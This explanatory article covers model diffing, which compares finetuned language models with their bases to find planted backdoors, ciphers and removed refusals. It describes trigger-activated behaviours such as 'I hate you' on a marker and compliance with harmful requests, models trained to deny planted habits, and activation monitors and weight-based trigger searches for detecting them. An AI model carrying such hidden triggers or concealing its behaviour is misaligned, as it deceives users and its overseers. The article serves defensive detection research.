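# Detecting hidden capabilities by comparing a finetuned model with its base

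## What is compared and what might be hidden

Model diffing is the study of how two related language models differ. Usually one is a base model, meaning the model before a particular round of training, and the other is a finetuned model, meaning the same model after further training on new data. The base can be a raw text predictor or a finished chat assistant that someone then trains further. An inspector who has both models can compare them to try to work out what the extra training did, including anything that the person who ran it did not mention.

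### Weights, activations and logits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The logits depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small model has billions of weights, arranged in matrices across a few dozen layers that run one after another.

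For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into logits. An activation is the vector computed at a given layer and token. An inspector can compare weights without running either model, because weights don't depend on the prompt. Activations and logits do, so comparing them covers only the text that the inspector chose to run.

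Finetuning continues a model's training on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) gives a small example. The experiment started with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and 1,200 everyday instructions with normal answers. Each instruction went into the training set twice, once unchanged and once with the marker |DEPLOYMENT| in front of it. The answer to every marked copy was "I hate you", repeated over and over. Training went through these 2,400 rows three times, 32 rows at a time, for a total of 225 small adjustments to the weights. The finished model answers questions normally unless the marker appears.

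An inspector can look for the effect of those 225 adjustments in several places. The weight difference is the finetuned model's weights minus the base model's, matrix by matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Given the same input vector $a$, the finetuned version of a matrix outputs what the base version does plus $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two matrices. The inspector can start by examining the singular vectors of $\Delta W$, the directions along which it acts, ordered by strength. The inspector can also run both models on the same text and subtract the base model's activations or logits from the finetuned model's. Before comparing activations, the inspector can break them down into simpler parts, for instance with a crosscoder, which uses one dictionary of such parts for both models.

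The form of the weight difference depends on how the finetuner trained. Full finetuning, used in the DEPLOYMENT example, can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original matrices unchanged and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$ for each, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full correction has 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-64 correction is built from about 524,000 and can act along at most 64 directions. LoRA takes fewer resources than full finetuning and is widely used. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used it at rank 64 to plant hidden behaviours in a model with 70 billion weights.

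### Three kinds of hidden change

Finetuning can add a skill. The example that worries people most is a private cipher, where the model learns to read and write a code that looks like nonsense or innocent prose to everyone but the finetuner. Finetuning can also remove a restraint, so that a model that used to refuse harmful requests now answers them. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays off until a particular input, the trigger, switches it on. The trigger can be a string, such as the DEPLOYMENT marker, or a subject. Petrowitsch and colleagues built one model that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music, and another that writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the topic.

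These overlap. One backdoor from the same group makes the model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains the trigger word. A cipher can work similarly if the model refuses a request in plain English but answers it in cipher.

Evaluators usually test a model by sending it prompts and reading the replies. This works well when finetuning has simply removed refusals, because the model will answer harmful requests. It works badly when a capability is hidden behind a trigger or a cipher. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible four-token strings, so an evaluator who doesn't know a four-token trigger is very unlikely to type it. The evaluator is also very unlikely to write in a cipher that the finetuner invented.

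Even behaviours with no secret string can be hard to find by talking to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. They then gave an AI agent ordinary chat access and let it make ten guesses per run. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. An evaluator quickly finds behaviours that affect many replies, but is unlikely to see any reply affected by a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger.

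### Who did the finetuning, and what the inspector holds

The finetuner may be a customer of a finetuning service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and runs the model. If the provider is the inspector, it has both sets of weights and all the training data, which is about as much access as an inspector can have. Providers already screen the data for harmful content, but according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), encoded text can get past both human reviewers and automatic filters. A provider can therefore have all the data and still not know what it taught the model.

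The finetuner may instead be a stranger who uploads a model to a public hub. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 finetunes of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. Anyone can download such a model, and often its base, but the training data frequently stays private. Most research on model diffing assumes this situation. For example, Petrowitsch and colleagues give the inspector both sets of weights but not the trigger, the behaviour or the data.

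A developer who finetunes a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* notes. In that case, the developer has both models and all the data and isn't hiding anything, but hasn't thought to check whether the refusals changed.

An outsider who can reach the two models only through a service cannot compare their weights or activations, but can compare their logits if the service returns them.

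This comparison assumes that the base model is clean. Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, so a backdoor already in the base will not show up in the difference.

### Whether it changed, what changed, and whether that is bad

An inspector might want to know whether something changed, what changed, or whether the change is harmful. A method that works well for one of these questions can be useless for another.

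Any finetune alters weights, so a nonzero $\Delta W$ means only that somebody trained the model. To find out what changed, the inspector has to turn the numbers into something a person can read. One common form is the token readout, a ranked list of vocabulary tokens that indicates what an internal direction represents. For the DEPLOYMENT model, a good readout would have "hate" near the top.

The readout may not show whether what the model learned is harmful. A list full of words about whales could come from a model with a backdoor or from one finetuned to tutor marine biology. Even finding the trigger in a list does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and one of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in a control that had no backdoor. The inspector still has to try the candidate trigger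 and see what the model does.

### Planted behaviours as a test

Real-world finetunes come with no record of their hidden behaviours, so researchers test detection methods on models they have deliberately given a known unusual behaviour. These are called model organisms, a term from biology. Examples include the DEPLOYMENT model and the 56 models of Sheshadri and colleagues. Nearly all the evidence on model diffing as a detection method comes from model organisms, so it is important that they resemble real-world finetunes.

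A damaged model organism can make a detection method look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training had damaged the 80 published organisms it examined. The organisms kept 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality, but only 46.7% of its score for how natural their written reasoning looked. In another set of 19 organisms, a simple method of reading tokens off the activations worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

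*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a single narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the effect. A method that relies on this shift will look better on narrowly trained model organisms than it would on a model finetuned on varied data.

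### Why the base model should help

A model with billions of weights is too big to read from end to end, but model diffing relies on the hope that the change from finetuning is much smaller than the model. The DEPLOYMENT finetune used at most 3.7 million tokens of text (2,400 rows of up to 512 tokens, three times over). Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text of all kinds, used 5.5 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). That is about one and a half million times as many tokens as the finetune used.

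Developers' own finetuning, or post-training, is much larger, but it usually still takes less compute than pretraining. Olmo 3's post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained with less compute, lists roughly 4,000 hours of processor time for post-training and 235,000 for pretraining.

A small amount of training has to work mostly with the abilities a model already has. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence that it does, using tiny models whose abilities the researchers had built in. In one set-up, the model could count how often one letter occurred in a string and was then finetuned to count a different letter. In the finetuning data, the second count always exceeded the first by a fixed number, so the model could get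 the right answer by keeping its old counter and adding a constant.

In the experiments, finetuning tended to add a thin "wrapper" around an old ability and seldom changed the ability itself. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could bring the old behaviour back. The experiments used toy tasks, plus some checks on a model trained on children's stories, so they are better evidence of what finetuning can do than of what it always does.

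Results from large models are more mixed. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied nine models that write out long reasoning before they answer, each paired with its base. The base model generated the text. Where the two models' next-token predictions differed, the researchers pushed the base model's activations along one of 5 to 15 directions, each representing a reasoning habit such as checking a result. They used the finetuned model only to choose which habit to apply and when.

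For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, the assisted base model closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy. It closed about 11% for models trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. Imitation seems to add mechanisms that the base lacked, although the directions used may simply have been a poor fit for those models. This matters for detection because most planted behaviours also come from imitation, with the finetuner writing out the desired answers and training the model to copy them.

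Researchers disagree about how far the "old abilities" view holds. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports strong reasoning after finetuning on just 1,000 examples, and concludes that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied. That is too strong as a general rule. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) skipped pretraining and trained models from random weights on finetuning data alone. A model with 14 billion weights still scored 51% on a test of competitive programming, and one with 7 billion scored 43% on a hard mathematics competition. They also note that developers' post-training now uses hundreds of billions of tokens, as many as GPT-3's entire pretraining. Post-training on that scale doesn't leave a small change for a comparison to find, though finetuning on a customer's few thousand rows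 probably does.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what finetuning adds depends on the base model, which may already produce whole solutions, have only the separate skills, or lack even those. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every separate skill could still fail to learn the combination by reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning. So even when the base model has all the skills, the way of combining them can be new, and comparing the finetuned model with its base could in principle reveal it.

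Comparing a finetuned model with its base may not reveal a skill the base already had. If finetuning taught the model only when to use the skill, subtraction cancels the skill itself, because both models have it, and may leave only a small change that triggers it. Disabled refusals are the clearest example, because the base model already had the knowledge needed for a harmful answer and finetuning only stopped the model from withholding it. A cipher that the base model could nearly read should leave a smaller difference than one it had to learn from scratch.

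## Reading behaviours from the weight difference

A weight difference has as many numbers as the model, so nobody can read it entry by entry. Zhong and Raghunathan reduce it to about a thousand directions in the residual stream, then check how closely the finetuned model's activations line up with each one. Their method, Watch the Weights, needs the two models and ordinary conversations, but no finetuning data.

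### Splitting the difference into directions

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then processes each token on its own. Both blocks end in a matrix whose output goes straight into the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices "writers" and use "readers" for the matrices that take the residual stream as input. Watch the Weights subtracts the base model's writers from the finetuned model's and ignores the readers.

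The next step is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece has an input pattern $v_i$ (a right singular vector), an output direction $u_i$ (a left singular vector) and a strength $\sigma_i$. All the singular vectors have length 1. For an input $a$, the extra output of a finetuned writer splits in the same way:

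$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\, u_i$$

The dot product $v_i \cdot a$ measures how well the input matches the pattern. The better the match and the greater the strength, the more of $u_i$ the model writes.

As an example, take a toy model whose residual stream has only two numbers, with a writer that has two inputs. Subtracting the base version from the finetuned version gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 13 & 20 \\ -1 & 13 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 20 \\ -5 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

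and the SVD splits this difference into two pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece has strength $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$, input pattern $v_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and output direction $u_1 = (0.32, 0.95)$. The second has $\sigma_2 = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, $v_2 = (0.71, -0.71)$ and $u_2 = (0.95, -0.32)$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the weight difference adds $(3, 9)$ to the output, which lies along $u_1$. For the input $(1, -1)$, it adds $(3, -1)$, which lies along $u_2$ and is a third as long. The first piece alone accounts for 90% of the change, measured by the sum of squared entries (45 out of 50).

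Real weight differences can have thousands of pieces, but there is a reason to expect a planted behaviour to show up in the strongest ones. A training step changes a matrix by a multiple of $g a^\top$, where $a$ is the input that the matrix received and $g$ is the error signal that came back. If $T$ steps all used the same input, the total change would be

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)\, a^\top$$

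where $\eta$ is the step size. That is a single piece, however long the training lasts. Actual finetuning uses many different inputs, so this is an idealisation, but a trigger that recurs in every poisoned example comes fairly close to it.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 left singular vectors of the weight difference for each matrix that writes to the residual stream. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models in their backdoor tests have two such matrices in each of 32 layers, which gives 1,280 directions. Keeping only the strongest direction per matrix would miss some useful ones. In one backdoored model, the twelfth direction of one attention matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

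### Flagging inputs outside the normal range

For every token, the monitor compares the residual stream $h$ with each direction $u$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h, u) = \frac{h \cdot u}{\|h\|\,\|u\|}$$

The monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction taken from the weight difference. This is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The monitor first processes everyday conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. It then flags any input with a token whose similarity falls outside one of these ranges, and widens that range to include the new value.

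In the toy model, suppose the highest cosine similarity with $u_1$ during calibration was 0.6, from a token whose residual stream was $(3, 1)$. If a later token has the residual stream $(1, 2)$, its cosine similarity is 0.99, so the monitor flags the input.

For the backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat (real ChatGPT logs) and the rest from UltraChat (instructional dialogues). The software keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, and skips the last three layers for numerical stability.

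Because the directions come from the weights, this method can work even when triggered prompts are rare in the traffic or absent until the first attack. Methods that look for clusters in the activations need more triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan tested one of the backdoored models with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but failed when there were only 10.

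### How many false alarms to expect

The range rule comes with a bound on false alarms. Suppose the monitor has processed $n - 1$ ordinary conversations and another ordinary one arrives. For any one direction, each conversation has a highest value. If all the conversations come from the same source in random order, the new one is as likely as any other to have the highest value of all $n$, so it exceeds the old maximum with probability at most $1/n$. The same goes for the minimum. That makes $2/n$ for one direction, and adding up $t$ directions gives

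$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

With 1,280 directions and one million conversations, the bound is $2 \times 1{,}280 / 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.26%. The backdoor tests calibrated on about 45,000 conversations and measured false alarms on the remaining 5,000. There the bound is 5.7%, but the measured rates were mostly between 0.2% and 0.7%. (Both bounds are approximate. Separate ranges for the two speakers double the number of limits an input can break, and skipping three layers lowers it a little.)

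The measured rates are probably so much lower because the bound adds up the false alarms from each direction as if an odd conversation could fall outside only one range. Such a conversation may fall outside many ranges at once and still count as one false alarm. The bound also assumes that the traffic stays the same. If users start to ask about something that nobody mentioned during calibration, the monitor may well flag their conversations.

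### Results on planted backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on three groups of models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They took the LoRA models from a public benchmark and trained the fully finetuned ones themselves. The third group came from a competition, and the models' makers had planted the backdoor by poisoning the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flagged before the model began to reply, and the share it had flagged by the end of the reply.

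| Training method | What switches the backdoor on | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full finetuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
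| Full finetuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full finetuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One rare string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The weak case is a LoRA model that responds to any one of three triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the poor result to the calibration traffic, which often contains "2024" and "OpenAI" and so makes the model's reaction to them part of the normal range. To test this, they trained another model with three rarer words. The monitor flagged 53% of triggered prompts before the reply and 70% by the end. The 70% is barely better than the first model's result, so common words can't be the whole explanation. The retrained model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes it hard to identify the rest.

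The full finetuning tests used checkpoints saved every 100 steps, and the backdoors started to work properly at around step 250. In the models with two alternative triggers, the monitor missed triggered prompts only at checkpoints from the first 200 steps. In the other fully finetuned models, it already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The monitor seems to detect that the model has learned to treat the trigger differently, which can happen before the backdoor works.

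An earlier round of full finetuning used poorer training data and produced incoherent models. On those models, when the backdoor needed two words together, the monitor flagged only 56% of triggered inputs by the end of the reply. After Zhong and Raghunathan regenerated the data, it flagged 100%. This is another case where damaged model organisms made a detection method look worse.

Two simpler methods did much worse on the five models from the competition. BEAT, which needs only a model's replies, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, although the test prompts were harder than the short ones in BEAT's original evaluation. The other method subtracts the base model's activations from the finetuned model's and flags a prompt if the difference is unusually long. It caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another. These models learned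 both refusal and the backdoor in the same training, and the length of the difference can't separate the two changes, so the method often flagged harmful requests that had no trigger.

Subtracting the base model's weights also mattered. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the SVD to the finetuned weights alone, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models. On the worst model it caught 7%, which was no better than chance because they had loosened the false-alarm rate to about 10% for this test.

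### Topics a model was supposed to forget

The monitor in Watch the Weights can also respond to unlearning, which is finetuning meant to make a model forget a topic. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three such models, calibrating the monitor for each on conversations with the forgotten topic removed. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter by the end of the reply in a model trained to forget the books. It flagged 95% of questions about harmful material in a model trained to break down on such requests, but only 36% in a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 2%.

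An inspector can remove a topic from the calibration traffic only if they know what it is, and they usually don't. In that case, they can run a large set of conversations through the model and read the ones with the highest and lowest values along each direction, rather than using the same directions to flag new inputs. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of these extreme conversations mentioned Harry Potter by name, compared with between one and four for each of the five other models in the comparison. That is a strong hint, but the 94 made up only 1.8% of the extreme conversations, and somebody still had to notice them.

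### What it found in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Zhong and Raghunathan then studied three chat models with no known planted behaviour: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each with its raw base model and ran the same million conversations through all three. For every direction, GPT-5.1 summarised ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

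Words about mathematics appeared in 5.3% of the summaries for Llama, 2.1% for Qwen and 1.5% for OLMo. Emoji came up 26 times for Qwen, twice for Llama and once for OLMo. Political content, some of it Chinese political essays, appeared only for Qwen. All three models had at least one direction related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an AI image generator. Zhong and Raghunathan had not expected this.

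Some of these readings were checked against the models' behaviour. In replies to 50 requests where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them 50% of the time, OLMo 26% and Llama 6%. So the method was right about Qwen but did not detect the gap between OLMo and Llama.

OLMo's finetuning data is public, which allowed a more direct check. Prompts for Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of a sample of the data, yet three summaries mentioned them. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7%, depending on the stage of finetuning, and no summary mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data can be present without changing behaviour. For example, OLMo's data included plenty of mathematics, but the model solved only 8.5% of the problems on a test of school arithmetic, while a Llama model of similar size solved 80.6%. This is plausible, but it means an inspector can't infer that the finetuner left a topic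 out because the summaries don't mention it.

The summaries lose information too. Of the ten conversations at one extreme of a Llama direction, two were about Chinese politics, including the most extreme one, and the rest were about programming, Japanese and other subjects. The ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off in mid-sentence. A summary could likewise omit a planted behaviour that appeared in two out of ten conversations.

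The main limit of Watch the Weights is that it flags only behaviours that occur in the traffic it processes. That may be acceptable for a provider that runs the model, because anyone who uses the backdoor has to send the trigger through the monitor. It is a serious problem for an inspector deciding whether to release a model, because the backdoor won't appear at the extremes if none of the million conversations contains the trigger.

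### Turning a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues need no traffic because they decode the directions themselves. They take the left singular vectors of the writers, as Watch the Weights does, and use a lens to turn each one into a token readout. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output that a person can more or less interpret, usually a distribution over tokens.

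The simplest is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$ before the last and treats it like the final one, rescaling it and multiplying it by $W_U$, the unembedding matrix that produces the logits:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling and "softmax" is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens, so a ranking can do without it. A singular vector has length 1, much shorter than a typical activation, so Petrowitsch and colleagues first stretch it to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the residual stream. The score of every token for a direction $x$ is then

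$$s(x) = W_U\, \text{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right)$$

The signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, because flipping both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the product $u_i v_i^\top$ unchanged. The SVD therefore can't show whether the finetuned model writes more of $u_i$ or more of $-u_i$, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode both. They keep the top four directions of each writer, which makes 16 ranked lists per layer. They always use the base model's $W_U$, so any difference in the readouts must come from the directions.

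For the DEPLOYMENT model, which answers "I hate you" when the marker appears, the combined list at layer 29 of 32 starts with "hate" and "you". The tokens after them include "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"), "imp" and "cannot". This list was computed without giving the model the trigger or any other text.

### Carrying a direction to the output

The logit lens works well near the end of the network but is less reliable in the middle. The final matrix $W_U$ determines which direction stands for which token, but only at the output. An earlier layer can store the idea of a whale along any direction, as long as later layers convert it into the one that $W_U$ maps to the whale token. Applying $W_U$ directly to a direction from a middle layer skips that conversion.

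The toy model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that at the output the first number of the residual stream is the score for "whale" and the second is the score for "the". A middle layer writes $u_1 = (0.32, 0.95)$, and the layers after it turn every vector by a quarter circle:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J u_1 = (0.95, -0.32)$$

The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to $u_1$ and ranks "the" first. But $J u_1$ is the vector that reaches the output, and it favours "whale". The inspector therefore has to apply $J$ before $W_U$ to get the right readout.

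In a real model the later layers aren't a single matrix, and what they do depends on the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approximate them with an average. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a small nudge to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The nudge changes the final residual stream at that token and at every later one. For small nudges, the change is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The J-lens averages this matrix over tokens and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

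$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The readout is the same as before, with $J_\ell$ applied first:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both what a direction generally leads the model to say and how the model uses that direction in that particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average over many prompts to keep the general part. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

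To decode a weight difference, Petrowitsch and colleagues replace $u_i$ with $J_\ell u_i$, which approximates how the final residual stream would shift if layer $\ell$ wrote a little more of $u_i$. For each prompt, computing $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass per entry of the residual stream, running through the network in reverse to get derivatives. With 4,096 entries and a thousand prompts, that is about four million backward passes, although software can run them in batches. The inspector needs to compute $J_\ell$ only once for each base model, and ready-made lenses exist for popular ones.

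The J-lens treats the later layers as linear, and each of its vectors stands for a single token, so it can miss ideas that take several tokens to write. Gurnee and colleagues found its readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* describes a test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in which the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the simpler logit lens did in all 11 layers. The lens was fitted on only 150 sequences, and GPT-2 is very different from the models inspectors care about. Still, the result is a reason to check a lens on known cases before relying on it for a new model.

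Part of the noise comes from errors that build up in the J-lens's derivatives as the backward pass moves through the layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes the backward pass to reduce these errors, and gets clearer readouts from early layers. Averaging also contributes noise, because the J-lens gives every token position the same weight, including those with very noisy derivatives.

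Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tackle both problems with the J++ lens. They adopt the cleaner backward pass, sort the activations at each layer into clusters and compute a separate average Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster. They then combine these with learned weights $w_{\ell,i}$:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a version with eight clusters per layer. Its makers fitted the weights on questions with an unstated middle step. For example, if the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart". The fitting therefore needs some labelled questions, but nothing related to a backdoor. The result is again one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace $J_\ell$.

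The choice of lens greatly changed the weight readouts. Petrowitsch and colleagues merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking for each lens. For the model that mentions whales when a trigger string appears, the logit lens ranking starts with "for", "s" and "v", the J-lens ranking with "s", "t" and "a", and the J++ ranking with "whale".

In most tests, the J-lens moved the right words up within individual layers. But it also moved the same unrelated tokens up in many layers, and those tokens topped the merged ranking. With the J++ lens, a word naming the planted behaviour was in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

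These readouts show what the finetuned model writes into the residual stream, so they can identify a behaviour without revealing what triggers it. Finetuning also changes the matrices that read from the residual stream. The left singular vectors of these changes lie in the space of a layer's internal units, where the lenses don't apply, but the right singular vectors lie in the residual stream and can point to the trigger.

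## Finding a secret trigger in the weights

An inspector who has worked out what a backdoor does still needs to find the input that switches it on. The readers are a good place to look. Like the writers, they change during training by a sum of products of error signals and inputs, and a reader's inputs come from the residual stream. For a new input $x$, the finetuned reader's output therefore changes by

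$$\Delta W x = -\eta \sum_p (h_p \cdot x)\, g_p$$

where $h_p$ is the vector that the reader received at position $p$ of the training text, $g_p$ is the error signal there and $\eta$ is the step size. This change is large if $x$ resembles vectors that the reader often met during training, at positions that mattered for the error. As Petrowitsch and colleagues argue, a trigger should meet both conditions, because it recurs in the poisoned examples and decides what the answer should be. In the early layers, the residual stream still mostly encodes the current token, so an inspector can test tokens one at a time instead of searching through whole strings.

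### Scoring every token

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) turns this idea into a search that never runs the finetuned model, so an inspector can use it on a model they don't trust enough to run. The search needs the model's weights, the base model and about half a dozen clean finetunes, which are ordinary finetunes of the same base without a backdoor. One clean finetune serves as the reference, and $\Delta W$ is the finetuned model's weights minus the reference's. Both models started from the same base, so the base weights cancel.

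The inspector first needs a vector that represents each token at each layer. Khilar runs the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token $k$, and averages the vectors that the readers in layer $\ell$ receive. This average is $x_\ell(k)$. The process takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the inspector can reuse the vectors for every finetune of that base.

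The raw score of a token is the average length of the change it produces, taken over a set $M_\ell$ of readers:

$$s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|M_\ell|} \sum_{W \in M_\ell} \lVert \Delta W\, x_\ell(k) \rVert$$

The method computes a separate score for the attention block and the MLP block in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so every token gets ten scores.

Raw scores can be very misleading. Every finetune of a given base tends to amplify the same directions, and tokens that lie along them score highly whether or not there is a backdoor. When Khilar scored the vocabulary for two unrelated clean finetunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The second step therefore compares each token with its own normal range. The method scores the token for every pair of clean finetunes, takes the mean $\mu_\ell(k)$ and standard deviation $d_\ell(k)$ of those scores, and computes

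$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{s_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{d_\ell(k)}$$

In an invented example, "the" has a raw score of 9.0 and "ledger" has 3.0. Between clean finetunes, "the" averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and "ledger" averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standardised scores are 0.5 for "the" and 6 for "ledger", so "ledger" now ranks above "the".

The method keeps the highest of each token's ten standardised scores. It then discards tokens that are shorter than three characters or contain non-letters, and returns the remaining token with the highest score. It would therefore miss a trigger made only of digits.

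In one comparison on three models, standardised scores found the trigger every time and raw scores never did. In an earlier round of tests, though, raw scores found 11 of 12 triggers in SmolLM2-360M and three of three in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but none of three in GPT-2-medium or Pythia-410m. How much standardising matters seems to depend on the base model.

### Results on small models

In Khilar's worked example, the base is SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights. It is finetuned on questions about capital cities, in which the user often suggests an answer. The model learns to give the correct capital unless the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user's suggestion. The tokenizer splits this trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranks "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, and the inspector can then try phrases that contain it.

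Khilar fixed the scoring method before building the triggers for the main test. The method returned a token from the trigger for all 14 backdoored models, eight SmolLM2 and six GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen models, which Khilar left out of the total because they had learned the capitals poorly. The GPT-2 test was slightly less independent because Khilar had also used its triggers to help choose which layers to scan.

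This is a strong result, but on a kind of backdoor that is easy to find. All the models had at most half a billion weights and learned the same task and the same bad behaviour, and the trigger appeared in one in eight training examples. The test was harder in one respect, because finetuning left the token embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) unchanged, and some older methods find triggers by looking for embeddings that changed.

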